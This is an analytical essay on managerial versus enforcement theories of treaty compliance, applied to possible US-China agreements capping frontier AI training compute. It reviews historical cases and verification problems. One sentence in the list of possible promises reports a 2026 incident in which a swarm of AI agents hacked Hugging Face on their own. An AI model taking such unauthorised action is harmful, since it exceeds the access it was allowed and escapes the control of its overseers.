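# Managerial and enforcement theories of treaty compliance, applied to agreements on AI

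## What the dispute is about

A treaty is a formal agreement, usually written, that creates legal obligations for the states that join it. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, Simmons (2010) estimated that about 3,000 treaties among several states and 27,000 between pairs of states were in force, covering trade, borders, weapons, human rights and much else. Lawyers and political scientists have long disagreed about why states keep treaties and why they sometimes break them. The disagreement now bears on artificial intelligence because governments have begun to discuss commitments to one another about it. Some of the commitments researchers are discussing would require a state to give up a technology that its leaders may think decisive for its security.

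A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Most important treaties bind a state only once it ratifies them, meaning that it confirms its consent through its own constitutional procedure, and no rule forces a state that has signed to ratify. Once a state has consented, no world police force can make it comply. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto the order. Most rationalist political scientists therefore conclude, as Simmons reports, that such agreements must be "self-enforcing". Each party stays in as long as it gains more from continuing than from quitting, and the penalty for a breach is whatever the other parties can inflict themselves, mainly by cutting off the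 future benefits of the deal.

International lawyers usually hold that states keep most of their treaty commitments, despite what that description might suggest. The American scholar Louis Henkin put this view most famously in *How Nations Behave*, writing that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" and "almost all of ...".

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, sympathise with the remark but deny that it is a finding. Writers repeat it, but Chayes and Chayes know of nobody who has supplied evidence for it, and it is unclear what such evidence would look like. They ask how Iraq's respect for the borders of neighbours such as Turkey and Jordan should count against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Iraq's record is close to spotless if one counts days, but poor if one counts neighbours. Chayes and Chayes make the same objection to the realist view, held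 from Machiavelli to the twentieth-century theorist Hans Morgenthau, that states keep their bargains only while it suits them. An observer can always redescribe a kept promise as serving the state's interest, so no case could refute the claim. They conclude that both views are background assumptions, which a scholar should choose for their usefulness.

That seems right about the sweeping claims, but narrower ones are easier to test. Researchers can gather data on whether a particular treaty changed what its members did, and Simmons describes a field that became far more quantitative in the decade before 2010.

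### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

Even if Henkin's remark were proven, it would not show how much treaties achieve. Compliance means that a state's conduct matches what the treaty requires, whatever the reason, so a country with no whaling fleet complies with a ban on whaling. Effectiveness means that the treaty changes conduct, or reduces the problem it addresses, compared with having no treaty. Depth is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

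A hypothetical example shows how compliance with a treaty, its depth and its effect can vary separately. Two states each plan to train an AI system with 100 units of compute, the computing power used to train or run such a system. A treaty that caps training at 120 units has zero depth because it requires neither state to change its plans. Both states will comply, and the treaty will have no effect. If the cap is instead 50 units and one state trains with 60, that state has breached the treaty but still cut its planned compute by 40 units. The second treaty has therefore had more effect than the first, despite the breach.

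Whaling is the standard real case. According to Chayes and Chayes, the members of the International Whaling Convention complied fully with the quotas that its commission set, and the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high. For years the commission counted the Antarctic catch in "blue whale units", with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or six sei whales, so a fleet could stay within the total while hunting the scarcest species. Late in 1993, after the article appeared, the Russian scientist Alexey Yablokov disclosed that Soviet fleets had secretly killed tens of thousands more whales than they reported, so compliance was well short of full. But full compliance would not have protected the whales, because the permitted catch alone was more than the stocks could bear.

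Chayes and Chayes recognize the distinction between compliance and effectiveness but still treat compliance as a fair first approximation to effectiveness, reasoning that governments ordinarily write treaties to reduce some problem. The approximation works well enough where negotiators know roughly what level of restraint would solve the problem. The whaling commission set the wrong level even though people had studied the industry for generations. For AI, nobody has established what limit would be low enough, or even which quantity a treaty should limit.

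### What the law allows after a breach

The main rules about treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which dates from 1969 and came into force in 1980. China is a party to it. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, which grows out of the settled practice of states. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this basic rule *pacta sunt servanda*. It applies whatever an agreement is called in domestic law. In American usage a "treaty" needs the consent of the Senate, but as Chayes and Chayes point out, international usage also covers the far more numerous agreements that presidents conclude by other routes.

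Article 60 sets out what the other parties may do about a "material" breach, which means repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. If a treaty has only two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to suspend or end it, in whole or in part. If it has more, the other parties may do the same with respect to the violator, or end the treaty for everyone, but only if they all agree. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator without waiting for the rest. Under some treaties, a material breach by one party radically changes the position of every other party, and any innocent party may then suspend its own performance. The drafters had disarmament in mind, since a state that has given up its weapons can hardly wait for a unanimous vote while a neighbour rearms. The same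 rule would probably cover a multilateral limit on AI. The Convention's procedural articles also require written notice and, except in cases of special urgency, a wait of at least three months.

Article 60 lets the injured state stop performing its own side of the treaty. This may hurt the violator badly in a trade agreement, but hardly at all in an agreement that the violator no longer wants. The law of state responsibility, a separate body of law, goes somewhat further and permits countermeasures. To bring the violator back into compliance, the injured state may withhold performance of other obligations it owes the violator, as long as it does so without force and in proportion to the injury. The injured state decides whether to use any of these rights and how much harm to itself to accept in doing so.

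### The two schools

The managerial school is named for the idea that the parties to a treaty should manage compliance together. Abram Chayes, a law professor and former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the Air Force, wrote its leading statement. Its members hold that most breaches are not deliberate and result from unclear terms, weak capacity and slow change. They think the best response is to clarify the rule, make every party's conduct visible and help struggling states, with sanctions playing at most a small part.

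The enforcement school holds that deep treaties, those that require states to change their behavior substantially, last only if violators lose at least as much from a breach as they gain. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom published the best-known version of this view in 1996. They accept that compliance is generally high but do not find this encouraging, because they think most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. They argue that deeper treaties are more tempting to break and therefore need stronger punishments.

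So the two schools can agree on the compliance record and still give a negotiator different advice. A follower of the managerial school would focus on definitions, reporting and technical help, while a follower of the enforcement school would focus on detecting and penalizing breaches.

### What states might promise about AI

Which advice is better may depend on the promise. Proposals for agreements on AI range from a telephone line to a complete stop, and most concern frontier AI, the most capable systems that exist at a given time. Roughly from shallow to deep, they include:

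1. Incident notices. Each government tells the other when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm that could cross borders. In July 2026, as Lim and Kok recount in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face on its own. Had the target been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have wanted to know quickly whether anyone in Washington had ordered it. A government that sends such notices gives up some secrecy and none of its AI programme.
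2. Safety tests. In the mildest version the parties only exchange methods of testing. In a stronger one, each government makes its developers test every frontier system before release and shows the results to the other side. This costs time and reveals something about what the systems can do. If a failed test blocks the release, the promise is already fairly deep.
3. Limits on training runs. The parties cap the compute that a developer may use to train a single system, or that a country may use in total. States forgo systems that they would otherwise have built, and each needs verification, meaning evidence that the other is keeping the cap too.
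4. A halt. No party trains anything more capable than what already exists. Each gives up the whole advantage that it hoped to gain from the next generation of systems, and depends on every rival doing the same.

The order is only approximate, because depth depends on what states would have done anyway. A cap on compute far above anyone's plans is shallower than a strict testing rule that delays every release by six months. A halt would also be shallow for a state that cannot build frontier systems.

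### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models, and no agreement between them sets a binding limit on frontier AI. What their governments agreed on in 2026 belongs with the incident notices at the top of the list above.

Lim and Kok report that the idea of an official dialogue on AI came up when President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May, but the two sides did not formalise it then. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system of notices for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) notes that Xi's visit to Washington later that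 week ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did issue matching announcements, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House, using Trump's preferred name for AI, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council used almost the same words, with "AI" for "SI". Neither passage defines an incident or gives a deadline for reporting one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthrough on the countries' fundamental differences.

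Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to become more transparent to each other. Lonergan does not consider them arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI development and have no verification or enforcement. If Lonergan is right, Articles 26 and 60 do not apply to them, and a government that kept quiet about an incident would not violate the law of treaties.

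Such a step can still be worth taking. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the notices require the two sides only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. The precedents are mixed, though. When American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, expected such a step to do little to reduce competition between the two sides.

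Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, amid what Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes as fresh friction over American restrictions on AI chips. That same week, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent had said before the meeting that the AI dialogue there would involve sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said the main result on AI was a shared view that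 humans should take part in military decisions that involve it. In his remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he did not mention whether the alert channel had opened, and he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

Thorbecke writes in a column, *The AI arms race has a new front* (1 December 2026), that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue as the race speeds up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

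## Why the managerial school thinks states fall short

Chayes and Chayes wrote their 1993 article for people who draft treaties and have to live with them, and they thought realist theory gave these people little help. If states comply only when it serves their military or economic power, the only way to improve compliance is to change their incentives, which in practice means sanctions. Chayes and Chayes considered sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They therefore presumed instead that states tend to keep the treaties they join, and asked what has usually gone wrong when a state falls short.

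### Reasons to presume compliance

They give three reasons for the presumption, without claiming that these will secure compliance in any particular case.

The managerial school thinks states tend to comply partly because reconsidering a treaty takes effort. Governments have little time for analysis and use it on urgent matters, so they do not weigh every commitment again each time it applies. Once a treaty is in force, ministries make it routine, and officials follow the routine unless circumstances clearly change. Opponents of the treaty inside the government mostly argue about what it means, and an official who proposes to violate it outright has to do a lot of persuading.

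Another reason to expect compliance, in the managerial view, is that a treaty already reflects its parties' interests. States that join a treaty have usually spent years shaping its text. Before the United States settled its position on the 1985 ozone convention, the State Department's draft needed clearance from the departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several other bodies. Chayes and Chayes think governments sometimes discover their interests through this process. If breaches of a treaty are widespread, they suspect the original bargain was a poor one. They admit that a state's incentives can change between signing and performing, especially if it gave up a lot to get the deal.

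The last reason states comply is a sense of obligation. Chayes and Chayes use the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's missiles. Without the treaty, a Soviet defence system would have led Washington to build its own or make some other military move. Building the same system in breach of the treaty would have caused broad hostility and spoiled cooperation for years. Chayes and Chayes also point to the care governments take over treaty language, which would make no sense if nobody expected the words to bind.

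This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a government that calculated its interests in every decision would also bargain hard over wording, which determines what others can accuse it of. It would also count a rival's anger as a disadvantage. The ABM example therefore fits a theory of interests about as well as a theory of obligation.

Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that states sometimes break treaties on purpose, or sign human rights treaties they never meant to carry out, but they think such cases are rare. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who reviewed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. The number could be low because governments honour inconvenient promises, or because they seldom make promises likely to become inconvenient.

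### Unclear terms

As lawyers, Chayes and Chayes treat unclear terms, weak capacity and slow change as defences that a state may plead. If the state acted in good faith and the other parties accept its defence, then strictly speaking it has not violated the treaty.

Treaties are unclear partly because drafters cannot foresee every case, and partly because negotiators who disagree often settle on a phrase that each side can read in its own way. Some treaties are far more detailed than others. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ran to two or three pages, while START, the later treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, was the size of a telephone book. More detail helps only up to a point, because a long list of forbidden things makes it easier to argue that anything missing from it is allowed.

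The ABM Treaty required each side to place its early-warning radars "along the periphery" of its territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union then put Pechora-type radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border. Chayes and Chayes think one could argue either way about whether that was still the periphery. The United States did not react, and some observers believed that its silence encouraged Moscow to build the next radar, at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres inside the nearest border.

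The United States also tested the limits of what it had agreed to. Under SALT I, the 1972 agreement that froze the number of missile launchers, each side promised not to hinder the other's satellites and other remote means of monitoring by deliberate concealment. American crews put opaque shelters over missile silos while they worked on them. The stated purpose was protection from the weather, but the shelters also blocked the view from above. The two governments did not settle the matter until SALT II, which prohibited such shelters over silos.

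In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, and Congress insisted that it keep to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty. The Pentagon set up a legal unit that checked each planned test against detailed rules and, by Chayes and Chayes's account, applied them conscientiously. But the rules were classified and often depended on design limits that an outsider could not see. The United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

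These cases show that treaty language leaves room for dispute, but they are poor examples of innocent confusion. Moscow may have placed the Pechora radars where it did to see what Washington would tolerate. Chayes and Chayes concede that such probing would ordinarily be hard to reconcile with good faith, but they excuse it as something both sides expected in the Cold War. Unclear terms can give cover to deliberate testing of limits as well as cause honest mistakes.

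### Weak capacity

Any government can refrain from testing a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, but to cut its country's sulphur emissions by 30 per cent it must change what power stations and drivers do. It must pass a law, write detailed regulations, inspect thousands of sources and punish offenders, and it may do all this in good faith and still miss the target. Rich states also have trouble controlling private actors. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's secret nuclear programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which presumably had some of the strongest export controls anywhere.

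The article's main example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each party must report its consumption of these chemicals every year. Four years after the treaty was signed, only about half the parties had fully complied with this requirement. Experts appointed by the parties found that most of the states that had not reported were developing countries that lacked the knowledge and technical skill to collect the data. The treaty's secretariat and members then worked to fix this problem, with some success.

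The case supports the managerial diagnosis well, since these states had little to gain by withholding the figures. For the same reason, it is weaker evidence about promises that states would gain by breaking.

### Slow change

Industries take time to change, so an assessment made soon after a treaty takes effect may make the parties look less compliant than they are. Drafters often allow for this with transition periods. START gave its parties seven years, in three phases, to make the agreed cuts.

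Negotiators can also start with a treaty that requires almost nothing and add duties as knowledge and trust grow. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties only to cooperate on ozone research, exchange information and harmonise policy. Two years later, when scientists had largely agreed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were depleting the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol required parties to cut CFCs by 50 per cent from 1986 levels by 2000. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out completely by the same date. European governments did much the same with air pollution, signing a general convention in 1979 and adding limits on sulphur in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988.

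Activists complain that some treaties begin with weak terms that every party will accept. Chayes and Chayes answer that a weak start can lead to serious work. The ozone treaties support this view, although the enforcement school argues that even their later steps required little of the parties.

### How much compliance is enough

Chayes and Chayes argue that the parties to a treaty should aim to keep violations within an acceptable level and need not insist on perfect compliance. They compare treaties to speed limits. On most American highways, traffic moves about ten miles an hour above the limit, but police rarely stop a driver within that margin, and few people think the speed limit has failed.

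The acceptable level of compliance depends on the treaty and on how much the parties rely on one another's performance. States have been strict about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In the 1970s, American pressure ended programmes in South Korea and Taiwan to build plants that could have extracted plutonium. But states have tolerated some breaches even in security matters. American presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations but never seriously moved to leave the treaties, because none of the violations threatened the basic bargain. No formula sets the acceptable level, and Chayes and Chayes say the parties settle it by political struggle, much as they settled the terms of the treaty.

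They also conclude that theorists have overestimated the danger of free riders. If a group of states gains more from a treaty than it gives up, the group will keep to the treaty even when others defect. But the whole arrangement might collapse past some critical number of defections, or after one flagrant breach by a major power.

The speed-limit comparison works where slightly exceeding the limit does little harm and the police can catch the driver later. It fits a treaty on air pollution much better than one under which a single undetected breach could give a state a lasting military advantage.

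### Persuasion before punishment

Chayes and Chayes expect transparency to bring national decisions closer to the agreed standard over time. They combine it with dispute settlement and assistance in what they call jawboning, a sustained effort to persuade a state to change its conduct. The other parties ask the state to explain suspicious conduct, and other governments, the treaty's secretariat and private groups examine its reasons. If the state misread the rule, the parties clarify it. If it lacks money or skill, they help. Once the state has no excuses left, it must either conform or openly defy its obligation, and Chayes and Chayes think that even a powerful state finds open defiance very uncomfortable. They cite the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviet Union eventually admitted was a breach and agreed to eliminate.

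Chayes and Chayes (1995) developed the argument into a book, *The New Sovereignty*. They argued that a modern state can hardly exercise its sovereignty alone. It needs to be a member in good standing of the organisations through which governments run their common affairs, and they saw the fear of losing that standing as the main pressure to comply.

The wording of a rule can make compliance easier to check. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea with its ballast water. Nobody could check what a captain did in mid-ocean, and repeatedly tightening the limits achieved little. In 1978 the governments instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep the oil and water apart. The tanks cost more, but a port inspector could see at once whether a ship had them, and compliance came close to 100 per cent.

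The Montreal Protocol went furthest in providing assistance. It was the first treaty under which the parties promised substantial money to cover the extra costs that developing countries incur by complying. In July 2011, its Multilateral Fund granted China $265 million to reduce its use of HCFCs, a family of chemicals that also damages ozone, by 2015, according to Pick-upau (2011), a Brazilian environmental group. Such a grant lets a poor government do what it already wanted to do, but it also makes compliance cheaper for a reluctant one. Its success therefore cannot show whether the obstacle was a lack of money or reluctance.

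Procedures like the Montreal Protocol's aim to help a party comply. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* explains that they can still end in harsher steps, such as suspending the party's rights. Cases still arise regularly under the Montreal procedure. When parties reported their data for 2024, nine developing countries disclosed figures outside their limits, and a document from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) lists eight that had not yet explained the excess.

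Coercion plays a larger part in some of Chayes and Chayes's own cases than in their theory. By their account, Japan agreed to a temporary halt on whaling when the United States threatened trade sanctions, after years of exhortation had failed.

### A test on European air pollution

The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a later addition to the European convention on air pollution, is a good test of the three explanations because it set numerical ceilings on each party's emissions of sulphur, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds. Parties had to meet most of these ceilings by 2010. Every party met its ceiling for sulphur, but several missed the one for nitrogen oxides. Germany's emissions of nitrogen oxides in 2010 were 23.4 per cent above its ceiling.

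Unclear terms cannot explain why states missed their ceilings. Germany's ceiling, for example, was 1,081 thousand tonnes, and no party has disputed what the protocol means. The parties also had about a decade to prepare, and unexpected developments account for only a small part of the excess. Limited capacity does not explain the failures either, since states with greater political capacity were no more likely to comply.

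The result for capacity is even less favourable across 176 national targets from five protocols under the same convention. Countries that scored one point higher on the World Bank's index of government effectiveness, roughly the gap between Finland and Portugal, did about 11 percentage points worse relative to their targets, after adjusting for how ambitious each target was.

Norway may show why. Expert groups warned its government early and repeatedly that it would miss its ceiling for nitrogen oxides. Officials knew of effective measures and in 1999 put the cost at a modest 200 to 300 million kroner a year. The state was capable, but for almost a decade ministers did little about these emissions, while other ministries skilfully helped the oil and gas industry to expand, which added to them. Harald Rensvik, then the top civil servant in the environment ministry, recalled that attempts to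 cut emissions kept meeting opposition from economic interests with backing at the highest political level.

But Norway does not fit the enforcement school neatly either. In 2007, after an environmentalist party gained influence over the policy, the government introduced a costly tax on nitrogen oxides without being forced to by a foreign penalty. The tax came too late for the 2010 deadline.

These findings are strong evidence against the managerial explanations for the states concerned. They are weaker evidence about the poorest countries, because most members of the convention have middling or strong governments, and a ministry that cannot count its country's chemical imports has a different problem from Norway's.

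### The CFC-11 emissions

The Montreal Protocol is the managerial school's best case, but countries' reports under it did not reveal a later breach involving CFC-11, a gas once widely used in refrigeration and to make insulating foam. The parties agreed to end CFC production by 2010, and Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"* notes that countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006. In May 2018, scientists announced that the air contained more CFC-11 than it should have, and inferred new production in East Asia. Emissions had been rising since 2013, so the detection lag, the time between the start of a breach and its discovery by the other parties, was about five years.

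Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced a large part of the rise to eastern China. They estimated that emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaigning group, had already spoken to the companies involved. In *Blowing It* (2018), EIA presented evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11 to make foam, and concluded that this was common practice in the industry. Traders told EIA that most Chinese foam makers preferred CFC-11 because it was better and cheaper.

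For the companies, this was plainly evasion rather than incapacity. Plastics Today's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018) puts the saving at about $150 a tonne and reports that firms kept legal chemicals on display for inspectors while producers moved from site to site. According to Cooling Post, local officials warned one factory before inspections.

The national government's role is harder to judge. None of this evidence shows that it ordered or wanted the production, and its inspectors did catch some offenders. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018, covering 84 tonnes in total, a tiny amount compared with one year's extra emissions. Officials denied any gap in regulation. Hu Min, a consultant quoted in Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*, called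 the production a one-off and linked it to China's need for tougher environmental law enforcement.

The aftermath of the exposure suggests that the government had lacked attention more than ability. In a 2019 paper that UNEP circulated to the parties, China described rewards for tip-offs and a new requirement that plants producing carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, install online monitoring. Inspectors seem to have found few culprits, since Cooling Post's *China urged to strengthen crackdown on CFC11 emissions* mentions only three small production sites. Emissions still fell. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) uses measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to estimate that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the average for 2008–2012. The episode was too short to delay the recovery of the ozone layer by much.

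So the case fits the managerial school's remedy better than its diagnosis. The companies broke the rule deliberately and for profit, and a lack of money doesn't explain why the state failed to stop them, since it had received large grants under the treaty. Yet emissions of the gas fell steeply within about a year after exposure and diplomatic pressure, without sanctions against China. Foreign instruments across the sea had detected the gas. The annual reports on which the treaty relied had not revealed the violation, because a government can report only what it knows and is willing to disclose.

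## Honest breaches of an AI agreement: unclear terms, weak capacity and outdated limits

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will allow anyone on its territory to train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Negotiators might well pick this figure because American law already uses it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. Chayes and Chayes would expect even willing parties to exceed such a limit sometimes, and the wording alone could cause a dispute between two honest governments.

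### What counts toward the cap

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Many developers also use some training text written by an older model, called synthetic data. Some train several models separately and merge them, for example by averaging the numbers inside them.

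Here is a hypothetical model that a company might build in this way:

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Writing synthetic data with an older model | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Training a separate coding model, later merged in | 2.5 × 10^25 |

An American official who counts only the computing done on the model itself gets 8.5 × 10^25, which is within the cap. A Chinese official who counts all the computing that made the model more capable gets 14 × 10^25, which is 40 per cent over the cap.

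Each could point to an existing law. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but does not mention synthetic data. The European Union's AI Act, which has its own threshold of 10^25, includes a recital that counts everything meant to raise a model's capabilities before release and lists synthetic data by name. In this example, counting the synthetic data changes the verdict because it raises the total from 8.5 to 11.5 × 10^25.

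A longer definition would settle this case but leave others open. A developer can have a model write thousands of answers to a problem, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on them. This closely resembles reinforcement learning, but the developer could also call it synthetic data. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, is even harder to handle. If the larger model's training compute counts towards the small model's total, one distilled from a pre-treaty system could be illegal as soon as the treaty takes effect. If it does not count, the small model benefits from a great deal of compute that no one counts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) left distilled models out of its estimates of training efficiency because this extra compute might distort the figures.

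Developers also make new versions by training an old model further. If three versions in a row each add 4 × 10^25 operations, the third has used a total of 12 × 10^25. California's wording would count all of them, but a treaty that referred only to a "training run" might not.

The managerial school would call these disputes honest, and at first they probably would be. But a company that knows which work isn't counted can move its effort there, so the disputes might not stay honest for long. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Replying for Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure takes no account of reinforcement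 learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers into more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. A government might tolerate such a shift to see what the other side would accept, which may also be why Moscow placed its radars so far from the border.

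### A cap that goes out of date

Chayes and Chayes describe slow change in industry, where power stations and factories need years to meet a treaty's requirements. An AI treaty would instead have to be updated to keep up with the industry.

According to Radar Digital, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic could therefore have released most of that year's models without breaching the imagined treaty, which would have had almost no effect on them. The strongest models may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on the same post.

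Nesov first guessed that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks several of them probably fall below 10^26. If the new estimate is right, a foreign analyst who relied on the earlier one would have wrongly accused Anthropic of a breach.

The main reason a small budget now goes so far is algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that get the same result from less compute. To measure it, Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, into a single capability score. They then assumed that a model's score C depends on its training compute F like this:

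C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the training method. Within a family of models that share one method, b stays fixed, so comparing the larger and smaller models gives k. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

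At that rate, the same operations do 6 × 6 = 36 times as much after two years. A developer who stayed exactly at the cap could then build a model that would have needed 3.6 × 10^27 operations when the treaty was signed. The estimate is very uncertain, though, and the range that Ho and colleagues give runs from no gain at all to fiftyfold a year:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^26 operations are worth after two years, in operations at signing | Cap that would hold capability constant |
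|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 50 times | 2.5 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^22 |

An outdated cap on compute would still slow AI progress. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, frontier models improved by about 0.55 points a year, and better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year if compute stayed fixed. So a cap that stopped all growth in compute would remove a little under half of the yearly improvement. Models would still improve by about 0.6 points over two years under such a cap, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

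Progress under a cap might also differ from past progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. If a cap rules out large runs, those methods lose part of their value, and an estimate of a sixfold yearly gain may be too high. But a cap would also give every laboratory a reason to put its best researchers on efficiency, and AI systems may speed up that research.

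The parties could lower the cap each year to keep pace, but a falling cap would also produce honest breaches. Cutting the cap sixfold each year would lower it by more than a third every three months. A company that started a three-month run of 9 × 10^25 operations under a cap of 10^26 would finish it under a cap of 6.4 × 10^25. The treaty would need to judge each run by the cap in force when it began. It would also need to set a deadline for finishing each run, or companies would start long runs just before every cut.

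### Which governments can see into their laboratories

Private companies do most frontier training, but treaties bind states. Under the law of state responsibility, a company's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the state directed or adopted it. If the treaty said only that the parties "shall not train" large models, a private laboratory could exceed the cap without putting its government in breach. If the parties instead promised to prevent such training, any company's overrun would put its government in breach, however hard the government had tried to stop it. Drafters often settle for a duty to take reasonable measures, which leaves the parties to argue later about what was reasonable. Such a duty gives governments considerable latitude, as the case of the Chinese foam makers who used CFC-11 shows.

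Frontier AI ought to be easier to supervise than foam production, because few companies can afford to train frontier models and those that do need very large data centres. A government will usually know who these companies are, but it may have no legal right to find out what they are doing.

In the United States, the states have gone further than the federal government in regulating frontier AI. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) criticizes Congress for inaction, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states with frontier AI laws. These laws rely on disclosure. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Large developers must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic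 risk from models they use only internally. The law keeps these assessments out of public records. Both the reports and the assessments go to California's emergency services office, but the federal government would have to answer to China under an AI agreement.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as trusting companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safeguards while public bodies check their claims. The checking is still the weaker part. California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns. In September 2026 the state created a system for certifying outside verifiers. Recommendations made in November would go further, requiring independent testing at every stage of training and letting the state order an emergency shutdown, but they are not yet law (Governor of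 California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model's training passes 10^25 operations, or once it becomes clear that it will. The Commission can then demand documents and run its own tests on the model. But the Act covers models that companies put on the European market, so it barely applies to one that an American laboratory keeps for its own use. It also excludes purely military systems.

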